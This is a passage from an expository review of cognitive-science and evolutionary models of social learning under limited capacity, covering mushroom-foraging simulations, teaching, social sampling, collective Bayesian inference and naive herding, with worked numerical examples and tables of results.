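U is the reward the learner can expect from making the best use of the description. C is the description's cognitive cost, measured by its entropy, which is roughly the number of bits of information it contains. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily this cost counts. Because C is a cost of thinking, the model is resource-rational in the narrow sense.

The learner's task is set on a grid like Witt and colleagues', and each individual has its own preferences over the tiles. The learner picks an individual to copy and gets a reward according to the learner's own preferences. It should therefore copy those whose preferences are most like its own, so it needs a record of what each one likes.

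Taylor-Davies and Lucas consider two ways of saving memory. The first is to describe each individual more coarsely, with one value for each patch of tiles. On a grid of 64 tiles, patches of four leave 16 values to remember per individual, and patches of 16 leave four. In their simulations, coarser descriptions lowered both the learner's rewards and the memory cost, and the best level of detail depended on λ.

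The second way is to sort people into groups and remember only what a typical member of each group likes. Suppose one set of preferences takes 50 bits to describe and there are four groups, so remembering which group someone belongs to takes 2 bits. Individual descriptions of 100 people would take 5,000 bits, while four group descriptions and 100 memberships would take 400. For four people, individual descriptions would take 200 bits and groups would take 208. In this example, groups save memory only when there are at least five people.

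Group membership gives the learner nearly all the information they need if members like much the same things, but little if their preferences vary widely. In the simulations, individual descriptions were always at least as good as group descriptions when λ was low, and group descriptions were at least as good when λ was high. In between, the better choice depended on the variation within groups, and group descriptions became less useful as it grew.

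The entropy measure quantifies mental cost in bits, but it doesn't show how much of a burden each bit is for an actual person. Taylor-Davies and Lucas rescale rewards and costs from 0 to 1, so a value of λ in their simulations can't be translated into minutes, effort or money. They also combine the cost of working out what someone likes with the cost of remembering it, although the two could differ. Inferring a friend's tastes may take many dinners, for example, while remembering them may be easy. Group descriptions also have an advantage in the simulations because the learner starts out knowing how many groups there are and who belongs to which, whereas people have to discover this.

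Taylor-Davies and Lucas call the work preliminary and did not test it on people, but an experiment could check its predictions. If people rely on groups to save memory, they should do so more when there are more potential demonstrators, or when they have something else to remember at the same time. They should go back to judging people one by one when group members turn out to have very different tastes and the rewards for choosing well are high.

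## When the people copied have the same limits as the copier

Most of the learners in the experiments so far could rely on someone who knew more than they did, such as a mentor or an expert. Taylor-Davies points out that when everyone has the same limits, low capacity increases the need for help but also makes everyone else a worse guide.

The 2026 simulations are the most direct test so far of the analogy with resource rationality, because they vary how much the learners can take in and give the demonstrators the same limit. Copying was most useful when both had intermediate capacity.

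### The mushroom task

Each simulated mushroom has several features, such as colour or spots, and each feature is either +1 or −1. Three features give eight kinds of mushroom, and six give 64. A hidden rule determines which kinds are edible. For each feature, the rule may require +1, require −1 or ignore it, so there are 27 possible rules for three features and 729 for six. The rule never changes during a simulation, so knowledge doesn't go out of date as it does in Rogers's model.

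On every trial, all the agents come across the same kind of mushroom, which is edible half the time, and each agent eats or discards it. Eating an edible mushroom adds 1 to an agent's fitness, eating a poisonous one subtracts 1, and discarding it changes nothing. Fitness works like a store of energy. Agents start with 5 and can't go above 10, lose 0.01 on each trial, and die if they fall below zero. An agent that discarded everything would starve after about 500 trials, while one that ate everything would survive until a run of poisonous mushrooms killed it.

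### Learning from what an agent happens to notice

An agent notices a random set of features on each trial, and its capacity, κ, is the average number it notices. In a world of three features, an agent with a capacity of 1.5 has a 50% chance of noticing each one. When an agent applies a rule, it ignores any requirement about a feature it hasn't noticed.

Agents learn for themselves by Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. Each agent assigns a probability to every possible rule. On each trial it draws one rule at random according to these probabilities and acts as if that rule were true. An agent that gives a rule a probability of 0.7 acts on it 70 per cent of the time. The more confident an agent is, the fewer rules it tries.

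Only agents that eat the mushroom find out whether it was edible. Each then compares the result with what every rule would have predicted from the features the agent noticed, and shifts probability away from the rules that were wrong. A separate setting controls the size of this shift.

Suppose, as an invented example of low capacity, that a mushroom is edible only if its first feature is +1 and its third is −1, and that an agent knows this rule but notices each feature only half the time. It eats a mushroom unless it notices a feature that breaks the rule, so it always eats the two edible kinds. Of the six poisonous kinds, four break one requirement, and the agent eats these half the time. The other two break both requirements, and it eats these a quarter of the time. If the poisonous kinds are equally common, the agent eats 5 in 12 poisonous mushrooms.

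Each time the agent eats a poisonous mushroom, it also lowers the probability it assigns to the true rule, because that rule gave the wrong answer for the features the agent noticed. This happens after about 29 per cent of its meals. Low capacity therefore makes agents choose badly even when they know the rule, and makes the rule harder to learn.

Taylor-Davies first simulated agents that learned only on their own for 500 trials. Fitness rose with capacity in both the simplest world, with two features, and the most complex, with six. In the six-feature world, even agents that noticed everything did not, on average, reach the maximum fitness.

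### Copying an action or learning from a guess

The simulations include two ways of learning from others. In one, policy-based social learning, the copier picks another agent at random and imitates its choice to eat or discard the mushroom. This imitation completely replaces the copier's own learning.

In belief-based social learning, every agent signals whether it thinks the mushroom is edible. The learner picks another agent at random and updates its beliefs as if that agent's guess were true. It then makes its own choice, and if it eats the mushroom, it learns from the result too. It therefore gets information on every trial, while an agent learning alone gets none from the mushrooms it discards.

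Policy-based copying mainly helps newcomers. If everyone in the three-feature example already knows the rule, an agent that copies another eats as many poisonous mushrooms as it would by judging for itself. But a newborn knows nothing, and copying lets it behave like an experienced agent from its first trial. It avoids the exploration cost, which is the poisonings it would have suffered while learning.

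### The inverse-U curve

In the first experiment, Taylor-Davies simulated 100 agents that learned only by themselves. After 500 trials, two newcomers joined them, one that used social information and one that did not, and the simulation ran for another 1,000 trials. Taylor-Davies measured how much longer the social learner lived than the other newcomer, running 500 simulations for each combination of capacity and number of features.

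With both kinds of social learning, the social learner's advantage followed an inverse-U curve as capacity increased. When capacity was very low, both newcomers did about equally badly. The advantage then grew, peaked, and shrank again as agents became able to notice nearly everything.

Taylor-Davies explains the curve by two opposing effects of capacity. Agents that notice more give better guesses and make better choices, so there is more good information to learn from. But they also learn faster on their own, so they need that information less. Social information is therefore most valuable when it is fairly reliable and the problem is still hard.

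In worlds with two or three features, belief-based learners with a capacity below about half the number of features died sooner than learners that ignored others. A bad guess changes a belief-based learner's beliefs and can cause mistakes on later trials, whereas a policy-based learner that copies a bad choice is harmed only on that trial. The harm disappeared with four or more features, because learning alone was so difficult that bad guesses made little difference.

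The harm depends partly on how belief-based learning works in the model. Learners give another agent's guess as much weight as the result of eating a mushroom themselves. They also connect the guess with the features they noticed themselves, though the other agent may have noticed different ones. In Witt and colleagues' simulations, the evolved agents gave a teammate's result only about a quarter of the weight of their own. Mushroom foragers that could discount guesses like this, or ignore poor ones, might avoid much of the harm.

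The second experiment allowed social learning to evolve. It started with 200 agents that learned alone and ran for 10,000 trials, again with 500 simulations for each combination. Whenever an agent died, a new agent replaced it. Fitter agents were more likely to be the parent, and the new agent inherited its parent's way of learning but none of its knowledge. One birth in a hundred had a mutation.

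Mutation alone produces some social learners, and more of them where agents die young and births are frequent. To correct for this, Taylor-Davies ran control simulations in which the social type behaved like everyone else, and subtracted that type's share in the controls from its share in the main simulations. The difference again followed an inverse-U curve, and selection for social learning was stronger in more complex worlds.

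Belief-based learning was harmful in a wider range of conditions than in the first experiment, and selection now also acted slightly against policy-based learning. Taylor-Davies attributes this to an effect like Rogers's paradox, in which too many agents copy and too few test the mushrooms. Copiers can then become rarer than mutation alone would make them, even though a single copier does well.

This experiment may exaggerate the fall at high capacity. Agents that judge mushrooms well die mostly from a background risk of one in a thousand per trial, so a population of 200 replaces itself only about ten times in 10,000 trials. Less capable populations turn over faster, so selection acts over more generations. The control simulations correct for the extra mutations but not for the extra generations of selection. The first experiment avoids the problem by comparing lifespans directly, and its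 curve also falls at high capacity.

The curve contradicts the prediction that social learning should help the most limited agents most, but it is consistent with resource rationality, which requires only that agents use the best strategy they can. An agent surrounded by others who notice almost nothing may do best to ignore them.

### Copying the successful or the majority

The first two experiments assumed that learners choose whom to copy at random. The third added two strategies. Learners with a success bias copy the agent with the highest current fitness, while conformists copy whatever most others do or guess. Taylor-Davies ran this experiment in a world of four features for 10,000 trials, starting with equal numbers of agents that learned alone and agents that copied at random. The new strategies appeared by mutation.

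Success-biased learners outnumbered conformists at low capacity, and conformists outnumbered success-biased learners at higher capacity. The difference was larger with policy-based learning. Taylor-Davies suggests that when capacity is low, a few agents get lucky and learn much more than the rest, so it helps to find them. When capacity is high, most agents know the rule fairly well, and following the majority protects a learner from any one agent's mistakes.

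Taylor-Davies estimated how often each copying strategy would lead to a correct guess or action. Success bias was more accurate at low capacity, and conformity was more accurate at high capacity. At low capacity, conformity also did worse than copying at random, although earlier work had predicted that it would always do better.

The invented three-feature example suggests why a majority can be so unreliable. Suppose everyone in a very large group knows the rule, and a learner copies either one random member or the majority:

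| Chance of noticing each feature | Copying a random member is correct | Copying the majority is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66% | 50% |
| 50% | 79% | 83% |
| 75% | 91% | 100% |

Agents that miss a feature always err towards eating, so their mistakes don't cancel out. Most of the group eats each poisonous kind when agents notice a feature only a quarter of the time, and discards it when they notice a feature three quarters of the time. Success bias has no advantage in this example, because everyone knows the same rule and any difference in fitness is due to luck.

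### When capacity evolves too

In the last experiment, capacity evolved along with learning strategies. Agents began with an average capacity of about 0.2 in a world of four features, so they usually noticed none of them. Capacity could mutate only on every twentieth trial, because Taylor-Davies assumed a basic property of the mind should evolve more slowly than learning strategies. The results are averages over 200 simulations.

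Average capacity rose steadily. Success-biased learners spread first, then conformists overtook them and stayed the most common type. Agents that learned alone almost disappeared right away in the belief-based version but declined more slowly in the policy-based version. Belief-based learners still eat mushrooms on their own judgement and pass on their own guesses, so they keep adding information. Policy-based learners add none, so agents that learn alone are more valuable to the others.

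These agents disappeared early, when capacity must still have been very low. This complicates the inverse-U curve, because copying at random had brought little or no benefit at such capacities. The results probably differ because learners could now copy the fittest agent. If so, the lower end of the curve shows that copying random members of a very limited population doesn't help, but copying its best members may still help.

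Higher capacity also has no cost in this experiment, and noticing more can only help an agent, so the steady rise was to be expected. A resource-rational analysis would include a cost for extra capacity, such as the energy a larger brain uses, and capacity would stop rising when that cost outweighed the benefit. The experiment shows which strategy suits each level of capacity, but it can't show how much capacity a species should evolve.

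### What the simulations leave out

The most important omission, which Taylor-Davies acknowledges, is the cost of social learning itself. Agents that notice almost nothing about a mushroom can still see exactly what another agent does with it. Conformists can poll the other 199 members of the population without error, and success-biased learners always know who is fittest. Real learners have to estimate what most people do and who is fittest from limited observations, and keeping track of many people takes memory.

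Taylor-Davies expects that adding such costs would preserve the inverse-U curve but make social learning less effective at low capacity, narrowing the range in which it is useful. A fixed cost would probably narrow the range at high capacity too, because agents that notice nearly everything gain little from copying. If the cost fell mainly on conformists, who have to observe many others, it could also change the capacity at which conformity overtakes success bias.

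Capacity in the simulations limits only what agents notice, much as the attention limit does in the hybrid learners model. Every agent can keep track of hundreds of possible rules and update them perfectly, with no penalty for the thinking involved. The simulations therefore test whether agents with less information gain more from copying, but they can't show whether copying saves thought. Supplementary simulations reduced the information available to agents in two other ways, and Taylor-Davies also varied other settings of the model. People with a poor memory or little time to plan might behave differently from these agents.

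The agents also face a particular kind of task, finding a fixed rule with no exceptions. Taylor-Davies suggests that agents that judged a new mushroom by its resemblance to earlier ones might cope better with missing features. Such agents would need less help, so social learning might be useful in a narrower range of conditions, or harmful in more complex worlds. If the rule could change, a population of capable agents could still benefit from copying whenever a change made everyone's knowledge out of date, or copying could spread the old knowledge further.

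### A similar curve for teaching

An earlier model of teaching produced a curve of the same shape for a similar reason. In *The Evolution of Teaching*, Fogarty, Strimling and Laland (2011) asked why teaching is common in humans but rare in other animals. In their model, an individual can learn a useful skill alone, with probability A, or from a role model who has it. The role model passes the skill on with probability S if the learner only watches, and with a higher probability T if the role model teaches. Teaching lowers the teacher's fitness, so it can spread only if those who inherit a tendency to teach are more likely than others to have teachers as role models. Relatedness, r, measures this likelihood.

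When teachers are rare and a share i of the population has the skill, those who inherit the tendency to teach have an extra chance of learning it equal to

r × i × (T − S)

Here i corresponds to the supply of information, and T − S to the need for teaching. If a skill is hard to learn, few role models have it, so i is small. If a skill is easy to pick up by watching, T − S is small.

The table applies their formulas to three invented skills. In each case r is 0.5, T is 0.9, and the skill doubles fitness. Teaching lowers the fitness of a teacher who has the skill by a tenth, and the ability to teach lowers fitness by a further 0.01.

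| Skill | Learn alone, A | Learn by watching, S | Share with the skill, i | Extra chance of learning | Fitness advantage of rare teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 2% | 1 point | −0.005 |
| Moderate | 10% | 40% | 43% | 11 points | +0.021 |
| Easy | 15% | 80% | 96% | 5 points | −0.155 |

Teaching spreads only for the moderate skill. For the easy skill, nearly every teacher knows it and so spends effort teaching it, but pupils would usually have learned it anyway. Fogarty and colleagues conclude that teaching should evolve for only a narrow range of skills unless the skills are extremely valuable. They suggest this is why meerkat helpers teach pups to handle scorpions but not what to eat, and why chimpanzees, which learn well by other means, seem to teach little or not at all.

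Taylor-Davies thinks the mushroom simulations show that the same result can hold for ordinary social learning, in which nobody makes an effort to teach. Fogarty and colleagues vary how hard the skill is to learn, while Taylor-Davies also varies how much the learners can take in. The agreement between the two models suggests that the curve doesn't depend on the details of mushroom foraging, although neither model has been tested against data on real species.

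Fogarty and colleagues also found that when individuals who had learned a skill could then acquire a more valuable refinement of it, teachers had a larger advantage and teaching evolved under a wider range of conditions. Accumulated knowledge gives teachers useful things to pass on that pupils couldn't easily work out alone. The supply of useful knowledge and the need for teaching can therefore both be high, so the curve needn't fall for a species whose knowledge builds up over generations.

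### When only communication is limited

In the mushroom simulations, capacity affects both supply and need. The model in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) changes only the supply. It simulates chains of learners, each starting from the beliefs of a member of the previous generation. The learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, whose true values are 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Each learner sees a single outcome, updates its beliefs and passes them on through a channel that preserves them as well as a limited number of bits allows.

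After 20 generations, accuracy depended on the number of bits as follows:

- Learners in chains that passed on two or three bits did worse than learners in chains that passed on none.
- From about five bits, each increase improved accuracy, but the chains did better than a solitary learner with one observation only above about six bits.
- At intermediate levels, accuracy often improved for some generations and then stopped improving.
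- After about nine bits, further increases made almost no difference.

Poor communication was harmful because it passed on false confidence. A channel that carries no information gives each new learner the same starting belief, that the three outcomes are equally likely, with about as much weight as nine observations, three of each outcome. If the learner then sees the most common outcome once, it estimates that outcome's probability at 5/13, or 38 per cent. Without this starting belief, it would estimate 50 per cent, which is closer to the true 70 per cent. When Prystawski and colleagues made the true probabilities 50, 25 and 25 per cent, even poor communication helped, because the belief that the outcomes were equally likely was nearly right.

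Accuracy here levels off at high capacity, whereas the benefit of social learning falls in the mushroom simulations. This difference supports Taylor-Davies's explanation of the curve. Each learner here still sees only one outcome, so better communication doesn't help them find things out for themselves. They still have a high need for other people's knowledge, and better communication improves their access to it.

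The low end has the same weakness as belief-based learning among the mushroom foragers, because learners have to accept whatever they receive. Prystawski and colleagues expect that real organisms would learn alone when communication was too poor to be useful. They also ask how social learning could have evolved if the first improvements in communication were harmful. They suggest that early social species may already have had enough capacity, because general learning abilities had evolved for other reasons.

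Choosing whom to learn from made up for some of the lost information. When learners favoured the more accurate members of the previous generation, chains could make progress with only about two bits. When this preference was strong, learning was faster with intermediate limits than with high ones, though progress often stopped after a few generations. The channel tended to make beliefs more confident, so learners could avoid people who were confidently wrong and learn from those who were confidently right. This fits the finding that copying the fittest works well for mushroom foragers with a low capacity. However, both models assume that learners can tell without effort who is doing well.

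Prystawski and colleagues describe their approach as similar in spirit to resource-rational analysis, since it looks for the best performance within a limit. The limited resource in their model is the channel between two learners, and there is no penalty for updating beliefs. Like the mushroom simulations, their model provides no evidence on whether copying saves mental effort.

### Earlier models and the human case

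Taylor-Davies writes that no earlier work had explicitly considered how limits on information processing affect the usefulness of social learning. This claim is too strong, because Kharratzadeh and colleagues had already included "limited cognitive resources" in their hybrid learners model. But every learner in that model has the same total amount of attention, so it can't show how the benefit of copying changes as attention increases.

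Other models limit memory. Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler (2023), in *Social learning and memory*, simulated populations of 200 individuals in an environment that switched between two states. When individuals could remember only one behaviour, they evolved to copy less as the environment changed faster, which is the usual result. When they could remember up to 500 behaviours, the rate of change made little difference. When they could also forget behaviours they rarely used, they copied more in less stable environments. A good memory lets individuals keep behaviours that are useless now but may be useful when the old state returns. *Memory, innovation and vertical learning*, a later model, also gives individuals memories that change and several chances to learn in a lifetime.

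*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) is the closest precedent. In its simulations, brain size limits how much useful knowledge an individual can hold, and it evolves together with the tendency to learn from others. Larger brains reduce fitness, but the knowledge they hold can make up for this. Individuals learn from a parent or from knowledgeable members of the parents' generation, whose own brains limit what they can pass on. Capacity therefore affects both the copier and the people copied, as in the mushroom simulations, but here greater capacity also carries a penalty.

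The mushroom simulations add a systematic comparison of capacity with the complexity of the environment. They also lead to a different expectation about large brains from that of Muthukrishna and colleagues. In a world of four features, an agent that notices all four has nothing more to take in, so it needs others less. Muthukrishna and colleagues instead treat capacity as room for knowledge, and there can always be more to know. Under certain narrow conditions, social learning lets knowledge accumulate. This favours larger brains that are better at social learning, which lets more knowledge accumulate.

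This difference matters most for humans, who have very large brains and still learn most of what they know from other people. Taylor-Davies suggests that humans remain in the middle of the curve because their culture keeps making their surroundings more complex, which leaves their capacity only moderate relative to what there is to learn. This is a conjecture, since complexity stays fixed throughout each run of the mushroom simulations. It would also be hard to refute unless researchers could measure an environment's complexity separately from how much its inhabitants copy.

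Comparisons between species face the same problem. Taylor-Davies predicts that the species that rely most on social learning will have an intermediate capacity relative to the demands of their environment. Comparing brain sizes alone can't test this, because a small-brained animal with a simple way of life and a large-brained one with a complicated way of life could have the same capacity relative to those demands.

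## Groups of limited learners

Foragers who notice too little are poor guides for one another, as Taylor-Davies found. But if the members of a group notice different things, or live at different times, the group has more evidence than any one of them could gather. Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, describe this in terms of resource rationality. A group has more senses, memory and processing power than an individual, and its knowledge can outlast the people who acquired it. However, its members have to spend time and energy on communication, can exchange only so much information without error, and may leave the work to others. A group therefore faces a different trade-off between resources and quality than a single mind does.

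Lieder and Griffiths define resource rationality for a single mind, and in Rogers's model the strategy that is best for each copier leaves the population no better off. Some cognitive scientists start with the group instead. They ask what it would believe if it made perfect use of its evidence, and how little each member would have to do for the group to reach those beliefs.

### A criterion for rational populations

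Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, call a population rational if, for any claim x,

P(a member decides that x is true) = P(x is true, given all the evidence the population has observed)

The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to x given all the evidence. If the evidence makes it 80 per cent probable that a berry is edible, a randomly chosen member should have an 80 per cent chance of calling it edible. No member needs to know this figure, because it exists only as the share of members who believe the berry is edible.

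Hardy and colleagues show that a simple rule, which they call social sampling, can produce this result. Each learner does the following:

1. Pick a member of the previous generation at random and note what that person believes.
2. Look at some new evidence, and accept the belief with a probability proportional to how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true.
3. After a rejection, pick somebody else and try again.

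A belief's popularity serves as its prior probability in Bayes' rule, and the second step supplies the likelihood of the new evidence. The group matches Bayes' rule exactly only if it is infinitely large and its members can see what others truly believe. Finite groups match it on average, but a rare belief can disappear by chance.

The numbers from one of their experiments, in which people classified gemstones, show how this works. A laboratory test comes out positive 60 per cent of the time if a label fits the gem and 30 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Each generation sees four new tests. Suppose that half the population accepts the label at the start, and that the four generations see three, one, two and three positive tests:

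| Generation | Positive tests | Probability from these tests alone | Share who accept the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 27% | 63% |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 57% | 69% |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 82% | 91% |

Someone who had seen all 16 tests, nine of them positive, would also put the probability that the label fits at 91 per cent, although nobody in the fourth generation has seen more than four tests.

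Each learner does little work. In the second generation the tests count against the label, so a learner could always accept the belief that the label doesn't fit and accept the belief that it does fit 37 per cent of the time. A learner following this rule would ask roughly two people on average.

### Gems and spaceships

Hardy and colleagues tested the idea on 600 people, in three separate chains of ten generations with 20 people each. Everyone in a generation saw the same four test results for each of eight possible labels. From the second generation on, participants also saw the final classifications of a random member of the previous generation, and could ask to see another member's as often as they liked.

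The share of people who chose a label correlated at 0.60 with all the evidence the chain had seen so far and at 0.88 with the latest four tests. In a regression on both, the latest tests had a weight of 0.91 and the total evidence 0.24. Information therefore accumulated, but far less than it should have, since the latest tests were only a tenth of the evidence by the tenth generation. Participants asked to see a second person on 19 per cent of trials. Hardy and colleagues fitted two versions of social sampling that allowed for this low rate, and these predicted the shares with an average squared error of about 0.018. A model in which participants ignored one another did almost as well, with an error of 0.021.

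In the second experiment, 1,000 people designed spaceships by choosing among eight parts, some reliable and some not. Participants saw one design from the previous generation and how its parts had performed on one or four flights. They could not ask for another design, and they learned nothing about parts missing from the one they saw. The table shows the five versions and each model's error in predicting which parts people chose.

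| People per generation | Flights shown | Chance that a good part works or a bad part fails | Correlation between choices and total evidence | Error, social sampling | Error, pure copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 60% | 0.43 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 1 | 60% | 0.39 | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 4 | 80% | 0.65 | 0.119 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 4 | 60% | 0.29 | 0.097 | 0.108 |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.096 | 0.103 |

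Social sampling predicted choices slightly better than pure copying in four of the five versions. It did much worse in the third version, where the evidence was strong. In that version, a part that works on all four flights has odds of 256 to 1 in its favour, so the rule predicts that nearly everyone will adopt it at once. People probably changed their designs more slowly. Yet choices tracked the total evidence best in this version. Hardy and colleagues argue that the exact rule matters less than whether people combine social information with new evidence in some probabilistic way. They did not measure effort in either experiment.

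### Following the popular, then checking

In *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning*, Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues (2021) had already used a version of social sampling for choices among many options. A learner first picks an option to consider, with probability equal to that option's current share of the population's choices. The learner then looks at the option's latest result and adopts the option with probability η* if the result was good and 1 − η* if it was bad. A learner who turns the option down starts again.

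Suppose three options have shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, η* is 0.6, and the first has just had a bad result while the other two had good ones. The new shares are in proportion to 50 × 0.4, 30 × 0.6 and 20 × 0.6, or 40, 36 and 24 per cent. Bayes' rule updates the probability that each option is best in the same way, if one option succeeds with probability η* and all the others succeed half the time. If the options also start out equally popular, each one's share always equals the probability that it is the best, given every result so far.

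The mushroom foragers used Thompson sampling, which means choosing each option with the probability that it is the best. Each forager had to keep track of these probabilities itself, whereas in the model by Krafft and colleagues the population stores them as the share of its members choosing each option. Varied choices in that model serve more to preserve evidence than to collect it, because every option's latest result is visible even if nobody has chosen that option.

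Krafft and colleagues looked for this pattern in a year of data from eToro, a website where people trade currencies and can automatically copy other users' trades. The data covered 57,455 users and about 3.6 million observations, one per user per active day. The options were the traders a user could follow, and a trader's latest result counted as good if that day's trades made money.

Traders with many followers gained more new ones after a good day than traders with few. A regression that multiplied popularity by performance explained 37 per cent of the variation in new followers, compared with 27 per cent for one that only added them. Performance over the previous 30 days explained less than 1 per cent on its own.

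The evidence that popularity tracked the Bayesian posterior is much weaker. Their correlation was 0.03 across all traders. Among traders with at least one follower it was 0.17, or 0.43 on a logarithmic scale. The best-fitting η* was 0.51, so a good day raised a trader's standing by only about 4 per cent compared with a bad one. If two traders were equally popular, one would need about 17 more good days than the other to become twice as popular. In simulations on the same data, higher values of η* led to higher earnings, so the users as a group learned too slowly.

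Users could also sort traders by number of followers, which by itself would help popular traders gain more followers. Krafft and colleagues acknowledge that the site's design may have encouraged the pattern, and that their evidence consists only of totals, which might hide many different ways of choosing.

Still, the model shows how copying could save thought. With η* at 0.51, a social sampler considers about two traders on average before choosing one, whereas looking at the profiles of all the thousands on the site would be impossible. The comparison doesn't estimate how much attention or computation either method uses, but those are the resources saved, so the saving is of the narrow resource-rational kind.

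### A rule that suits the group better than its members

The criterion for a rational population has no cost term. It compares the group with an ideal reasoner who has unlimited time, and limits on thinking enter only through the easy rule each member follows. It also doesn't require members to choose the option most likely to be right.

In the gemstone example, 91 per cent of the fourth generation accept the label, which has a 91 per cent chance of being correct given the evidence. The probability that a randomly chosen member is right is therefore 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09, or about 84 per cent. A member who asked the whole previous generation, combined their answers with the new tests and chose the likelier belief would be right 91 per cent of the time. If a right answer were worth 10, the extra accuracy would be worth about 0.7. A resource-rational individual would stay with social sampling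 only if the effort of asking and calculating outweighed this gain.

But if everyone chose the likelier belief, everyone in the first generation would accept the label after its three positive tests. Second-generation learners who could only adopt others' beliefs would find nobody who doubted the label, so the other belief could never return. Hardy and colleagues note that accumulation can fail when people always pick the best-supported answer, and that this may be more common when financial incentives are large.

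The conflict resembles the free-riding in Rogers's model, except that the most accurate choosers both benefit from the variety of other people's beliefs and reduce it. Copying may thus let limited individuals come close to an ideal that none of them could compute. But natural selection on individuals, or each person's own weighing of costs and benefits, won't necessarily lead to the copying rule that achieves this.

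### The planet and the fish

Social sampling works partly because each learner adopts one person's belief at a time. People who hear several opinions must decide how to combine them, and the opinions may not be independent. Fränken and colleagues studied this with a game in which players judge which of two planets they are on. On Planet Blue, two thirds of the fish are blue and the rest are red, and Planet Red has the reverse. On each of ten turns, a player may catch a fish and then rates which planet they seem to be on, from highly confident blue to highly confident red. Player A also sees the earlier ratings of players B and C, but never their fish.

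The three models that Fränken and colleagues compared each add a step to the one before:

- A Level-0 learner uses only their own fish.
- A Level-1 learner also works out which fish the others probably caught from their ratings, on the assumption that nobody has seen anybody else's ratings.
- A Level-2 learner also allows for who could see whom, and assumes that the others reason correctly from what they see.

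In the second experiment, A catches a red fish, B catches a blue one, and C later catches a red one. In one version, C can see B's ratings, so C should lean towards blue at first and move to neutral after catching the red fish. A Level-1 player takes C's neutral rating to mean that C has caught nothing, and so counts one red fish and one blue. A Level-2 player realises that C must have caught a red fish to offset B's influence, and favours Planet Red.

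The first experiment used simulated players for B and C, while the other two used groups of three real people. For each model, the table shows the number of people playing A whom it described best. Both models include a tendency to repeat one's previous rating, which improved the fit for most people.

| Experiment | People playing A | Level-1 | Level-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated partners, three versions | 146 | 48% | 24% |
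| 2. Real partners, players told that C sees B | 21 | 62% | 10% |
| 3. Real partners, B and C independent, players not told | 22 | 41% | 23% |
| 3. Real partners, C sees B, players not told | 21 | 29% | 29% |

Face-value reasoning was the most common kind in the first two experiments, but the last row is a tie, and each percentage in the last three rows represents 13 people or fewer. Some people did correct for shared sources. When Fränken and colleagues told players in the first experiment that C could see B, the average rating moved towards Planet Red, which the evidence supported, but only 34 per cent of players ended up favouring it.

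Level-2 reasoning was also risky. In the last version of the third experiment, the Level-2 model slightly favored Planet Blue even though the players had caught two red fish and one blue between them. The model assumed that the real players reasoned carefully when they gave their ratings, but most did not. It also used A's guesses about who could see whom, which were often wrong and may explain part of the error.

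Fränken and colleagues conclude that naive aggregation is surprisingly robust, and suggest that societies may reach a better balance of accuracy and computation if everyone uses it. The data for this are thin. Only 45 to 52 per cent of the A players in the second and third experiments ended up favouring Planet Red, and their average final ratings were never much more than one standard error from neutral. The task was also nearly balanced, since someone who had seen all three fish would have given Planet Red only a 67 per cent chance.

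### Counting the same evidence twice

Face-value reasoning causes larger errors in longer chains. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, consider people who act in turn, see all earlier actions, and assume that each person acted only on their own evidence. The third person then counts the first person's evidence twice, because it also shaped what the second person did. The fourth person counts it four times, once through the first person, once through the second and twice through the third.

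In a hypothetical version of the fish game, each player catches one fish and announces the exact odds. The planet is red, but the first two players happen to catch blue fish. Everyone after them catches red fish.

| Player | Times the first fish counts | Correct odds | Naive odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 to 1 for blue | 4 to 1 for blue |
| 3 | 2 | 2 to 1 for blue | 4 to 1 for blue |
| 4 | 4 | Even | 16 to 1 for blue |
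| 5 | 8 | 2 to 1 for red | 256 to 1 for blue |
| 6 | 16 | 4 to 1 for red | 65,536 to 1 for blue |

The naive players grow more certain of the wrong planet as the evidence against it accumulates. In simulations of Eyster and Rabin's main example, in which some pieces of evidence are stronger than others, the group became fully confident in the wrong answer 11 per cent of the time.

Naive adding-up does not always save effort, and here the correct calculation is easier. Each player's announcement already includes the information in all earlier ones, so player 6 only needs to double player 5's odds in favour of red. This shortcut is safe only if player 5 has also reasoned correctly.

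The order in which people speak matters a lot. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, analyse people who start with independent opinions and then repeatedly replace their own opinion with an average of their neighbours'. These people also count the same opinions many times, but a large group still converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the group grows. When attention is mutual and everyone weights their neighbours equally, a person's influence is their number of links divided by the total for the group. In a circle of 100 people who each listen to themselves and two neighbours, each person's influence is 1 per cent. If the 100 instead listen only to themselves and one central person, who listens to everyone, that person's first opinion makes up about a third of the final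 consensus, and this share hardly changes in a bigger group.

Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested double counting with 1,040 people in sequences of 40. Each person had a private clue that alone would make them right 69 per cent of the time, and saw each earlier guess with a probability of either 25 or 75 per cent. Among the last eight people in a sequence, seeing others' guesses raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when they saw few guesses and by 4.1 points when they saw many. Fully rational players who saw many guesses would have been right at least 96 per cent of the time. In a variant, the first 32 people saw only their own clues, so their guesses were independent. The last eight were then right 72.5 per cent of the time when they saw many guesses and 68.2 per cent when they saw few.

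Double counting explains why more information made people less accurate in the main experiment, but people also underused social information, as Morin and colleagues found in many other tasks. In the variant, people with the sparser view saw about eight independent guesses and did no better than someone using a private clue alone. If the earlier players had followed their clues, going with the majority of the eight would have been right about 86 per cent of the time. Underuse reduced these players' accuracy more than double counting did.

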